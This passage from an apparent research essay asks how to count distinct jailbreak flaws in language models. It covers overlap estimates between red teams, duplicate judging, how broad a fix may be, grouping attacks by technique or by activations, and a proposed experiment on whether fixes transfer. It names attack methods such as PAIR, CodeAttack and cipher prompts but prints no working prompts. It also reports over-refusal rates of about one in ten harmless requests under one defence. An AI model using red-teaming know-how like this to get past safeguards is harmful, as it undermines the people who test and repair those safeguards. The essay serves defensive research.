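The estimate assumes that people match the finds correctly. Johansson, Samelius and colleagues (2020), in *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, measured the effect of matching errors. Eight observers tried to identify 16 captive snow leopards by their spots, using photographs that automatic cameras took on 40 occasions. They misclassified 12.5% of the occasions, and the resulting population estimates were 35% too high on average.

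The observers counted one leopard as two about three times as often as they counted two as one. Counting one as two raises the population estimate in two ways, because it adds an animal that doesn't exist and removes a recapture of one that does. A judge who mistakes reworded jailbreaks for new ones would inflate the estimated number of undiscovered flaws in the same way. The researchers could measure their error because they knew there were 16 leopards, but nobody can measure the error for jailbreaks without first choosing a criterion.

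The estimate also assumes that the two searches are independent. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this assumption on a related problem, counting an AI agent's actions when every log of them is incomplete. In the main live test, a method that compared the logs with a record of the final state gave a range containing the true number in 269 of 277 runs. When the estimate used only two logs that lost records in the same outages, the range contained the true number in 10 runs. This estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, and about 56 actions were missing from both logs.

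Two jailbreak teams that take their ideas from the same public forums could make a similar error. Both would miss any flaw that only an unfamiliar technique reveals, and the large overlap between their findings would then suggest that they had found nearly everything.

Theodoro also tested imperfect matching. In simulations where records had exact identifiers, about 95% of the ranges contained the true number. Matching records by what the action did lowered this to 89% in one environment and 40% in another, and nothing in the output revealed the drop. Jailbreak reports have no exact identifiers, so matching them is likely to be even less reliable.

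A further assumption is that every flaw is equally easy to find. Research on rediscovery, the independent discovery of a vulnerability someone else has already reported, suggests that this is false for ordinary software. Atefi and colleagues found that the chance of rediscovery varied significantly by type of flaw. Rediscoveries were also most common soon after the first report, which they interpreted as evidence that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find. If both teams mostly find the easy flaws, they will find many of the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

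Teams can also specialise, which has the opposite effect. In Chromium, Google's own staff and tools most often reported memory-bounds errors, while outsiders most often reported the use of expired pointers. Two teams with different specialities will have a small overlap even if each has found nearly all the flaws it is good at finding, so the estimate will be too high.

Rediscovery rates depend on who decides what is a duplicate. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 mostly serious vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% were discovered independently more than once. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. In an earlier version, they had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chromium's tracker, but some of these marked repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automated testing system. After checking the records by hand, they reported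 a 3% decrease in the rates for both Chrome and Firefox.

Finally, the set of flaws must stay the same between the two searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the overlap method as a way to estimate vulnerabilities in code that isn't changing. Suppose a developer retrains a classifier after the first team reports, and this closes ten of its 20 flaws. The second team can no longer find those ten, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises, even though the safeguards have improved.

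Spring rejects overlap estimates for fuzzing because the searches aren't independent and it isn't obvious when two crashes are the same vulnerability. Both objections apply at least as strongly to jailbreaks. An estimate might still be useful for comparing two versions of a model if the same teams test both with the same judge. The estimated totals would be unreliable, but some of the errors might cancel out in the comparison.

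### How broad a fix may be

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people agreed on what counts as one fix. Spring points out that the one-fix rule only moves the problem, because someone still has to decide whether several code changes are one fix or two.

Developers sometimes choose very narrow fixes. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. If vulnerabilities are counted by such patches, every rewording that still works counts as a new vulnerability.

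Obidov and colleagues' defence is at the other extreme. Without it, the five models refused 71% of harmful prompts on average, and every version of the defence raised this to over 96%.

| Harmful examples used to build the defence | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 98.3% | 11.1% |
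| Optimised strings | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All of these | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The researchers' choice of examples made little difference, so the one-fix rule would probably count handwritten jailbreaks and optimised strings as one flaw under this defence. That count depends on the developer accepting that the model will wrongly refuse about one in ten harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer who serves many chemists or security researchers may not be able to accept that rate, and would then have more flaws to repair separately.

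### Which level of description matters

People may agree on the facts about two attacks and still describe them at different levels of generality. Maple and colleagues' benchmark includes attacks from all eight of their categories but not all 17 techniques. A developer could therefore fix something in every category and still leave some techniques unaddressed.

The same disagreement arises in ordinary software. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in packages for the programming platform Node.js, tracks "recurrences", in which a package has another vulnerability of the same CWE class after a patch that blocks the earlier exploit. Recurrences made up 45% of cases in 2026 (125 of 278). Someone who counts classes of weakness would treat a recurrence as the same problem returning, but the one-fix rule counts it as a new vulnerability because the old patch still works.

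Both descriptions are useful. The person who writes the next patch needs to know exactly what the old one missed, while a manager may want to know that the same team keeps making the same kind of mistake. For jailbreaks, the two descriptions might be a gap in how the model handles one cipher and a general failure to train on encoded text. A report could record both, as CVE records do when they give a vulnerability its own identifier and name its weakness class.

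### Whether sameness lasts across versions

Two jailbreaks might share a fix on one version of a model but need separate fixes on the next. Ball and colleagues got different results on Qwen and MPT, but these models are unrelated, so the difference is only a rough guide to how successive versions of one model would differ.

The experiment by Chang and colleagues is better evidence because models from the same training run shared more of their reliable jailbreaks than models from separate runs on the same text. A new version made by further training an old model will therefore probably keep more of the old model's weaknesses than one trained from scratch. But the experiment compared which prompts worked and didn't compare which fixes transferred, so the groups of related jailbreaks could still change.

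A developer could handle this by attaching each verdict to a model version, as CVE records do. If R1 and R2 are duplicates on one version, the developer would test a few examples of each on the next version before assuming that one repair is still enough for both. This would make the list of records longer, and many of them would be about old models.

### Whether one criterion can serve every purpose

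A bounty judge has to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same vulnerability before a fix exists. A developer can wait for tests, and an evaluator mainly needs to avoid giving near-copies too much weight. Researchers who count software vulnerabilities already use different rules for different purposes.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can rediscover 95 known vulnerabilities, credits a model only for a strict match with the known vulnerability. But to estimate the work its findings would create for human reviewers, it groups reports that describe the same actionable issue. Having both rules makes sense because a report that fails the strict test could still take up a reviewer's time.

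*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) requires a match in location, root cause, trigger and impact. The researchers checked matches by hand because comparing keywords was too unreliable. GPT-5.5 found the assigned bug in 5 of 18 attempts, but it found only three of the six distinct bugs, even counting any it found during other tasks. *MobileCybench* (2026) similarly reports 77 test configurations in which an AI agent triggered a vulnerability, but only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. In both papers, the larger number measures how often agents succeed, while the smaller one measures how many of the software's vulnerabilities they found.

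The one serious drawback of using several criteria for jailbreaks is that a company could choose whichever count suits it each time. It could largely prevent suspicion that it is doing so by announcing in advance which criterion it will use for each purpose. Finders could then object if it used a different one.

### Studies that come close to a comparison

No study seems to have built a separate fix for each of many jailbreak techniques, tested every fix on every technique, and compared the results with the other ways of grouping attacks. Ball and colleagues came closest, and their activation clusters and steering tests gave very different counts on the same models and prompts. But a steering vector isn't necessarily a fix a company could use.

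*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trains models to recognise the basic operations that jailbreaks perform on a request. The defence handled unfamiliar attacks better when its training examples were based on the attack methods ReNeLLM and CodeAttack than when they were based on PAIR and FlipAttack. The researchers suggest that similarity of meaning may matter more here than the attack's surface structure. If so, grouping jailbreaks by visible technique would be a poor way to predict whether a fix for one works on others, but they didn't measure this directly.

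*BASIS* (2026) trained a detector on each of six types of prompt injection and tested each one on all six types. Every combination had a perfect score for ranking attacks above clean text. The six types may have something in common, or the clean text may have been too easy to recognise. Since the scores are all the same, they can't show which types belong together. A similar study of jailbreaks would need harmless prompts that closely resemble the attacks, such as role-play and messages in cipher.

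### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment could test 50 attacks, with two differently worded attacks for each of 20 techniques and ten more that each combine two techniques. The testers would need a model whose weights they could study, protected by at least one separate classifier. Each attack would have to succeed often enough on the unrepaired system for the testers to measure a drop after a repair.

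The testers would then build one fix per technique, using only the first of its two attacks. Every fix would use the same amount of training data and meet the same limit on false refusals, for both ordinary and dangerous-sounding requests. They would test each fix on all 50 attacks, including the second attack for its own technique, which would show whether the fix works beyond the original wording. They would also need a fix built from plain harmful requests as a control.

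With 100 former successes per attack, an entry of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.08, compared with nearly 0.18 with the 20 per attack that Ball and colleagues used. The full table would take 20 × 50 × 100 = 100,000 attempts. The testers should repeat it with a different kind of fix, for example by retraining the model instead of the classifier. Both tables together would take 200,000 attempts, only about a tenth of the roughly two million that Angell and colleagues ran to study attack transfer.

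Next, the testers would group the 20 techniques by fix transfer and compare the result with groupings by shared technique labels, similar activations and success on the same models. One simple measure is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree. For the four reports, the possible groupings are:

- by fix: {R1, R2}, {R3}, {R4};
- by technique, if role-play dominates in R3: {R1, R2, R3}, {R4};
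- by activations: {R1, R2, R4}, {R3}.

Four reports make six pairs. The grouping by fix agrees with each of the other groupings on four pairs, but the groupings by technique and by activations agree with each other on only two.

This measure needs a correction for chance when there are many attacks, because most pairs of attacks will be in different groups under any criterion. For example, two groupings could each divide 20 techniques into ten groups of two and have no group in common. They would still agree on 170 of the 190 possible pairs, or 89%. The testers should compare the agreement with what they get after randomly shuffling the group labels.

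If technique labels reliably predicted whether a fix for one attack would also stop another, a bounty judge could decide most cases by reading the prompts. If activations were much better predictors, anyone with the model's weights could still sort reports before building a fix. The cause-based view would gain support if fixes also transferred between attacks that look different but that researchers had predicted would exploit the same gap in training, such as a cipher and a little-used language.

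The table might also have no clear groups, with transfer falling gradually from one attack to the next. That would favour the view that jailbreaks aren't separate flaws, at least for that system. Or there might be clear groups that change completely when the testers retrain the model instead of the classifier. A developer could then give a count of flaws only for a particular kind of fix. Groups that stayed the same under both kinds of fix, and on the next version of the model, would be the best evidence that the system has distinct flaws.

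The experiment would treat fix transfer as the standard, so it couldn't show that fix transfer is the right standard for every purpose. If one fix stopped both R1 and R4, the developer would have one repair to make. A bounty programme might still pay both finders, since the developer could have needed both reports to see how broad the fix had to be.
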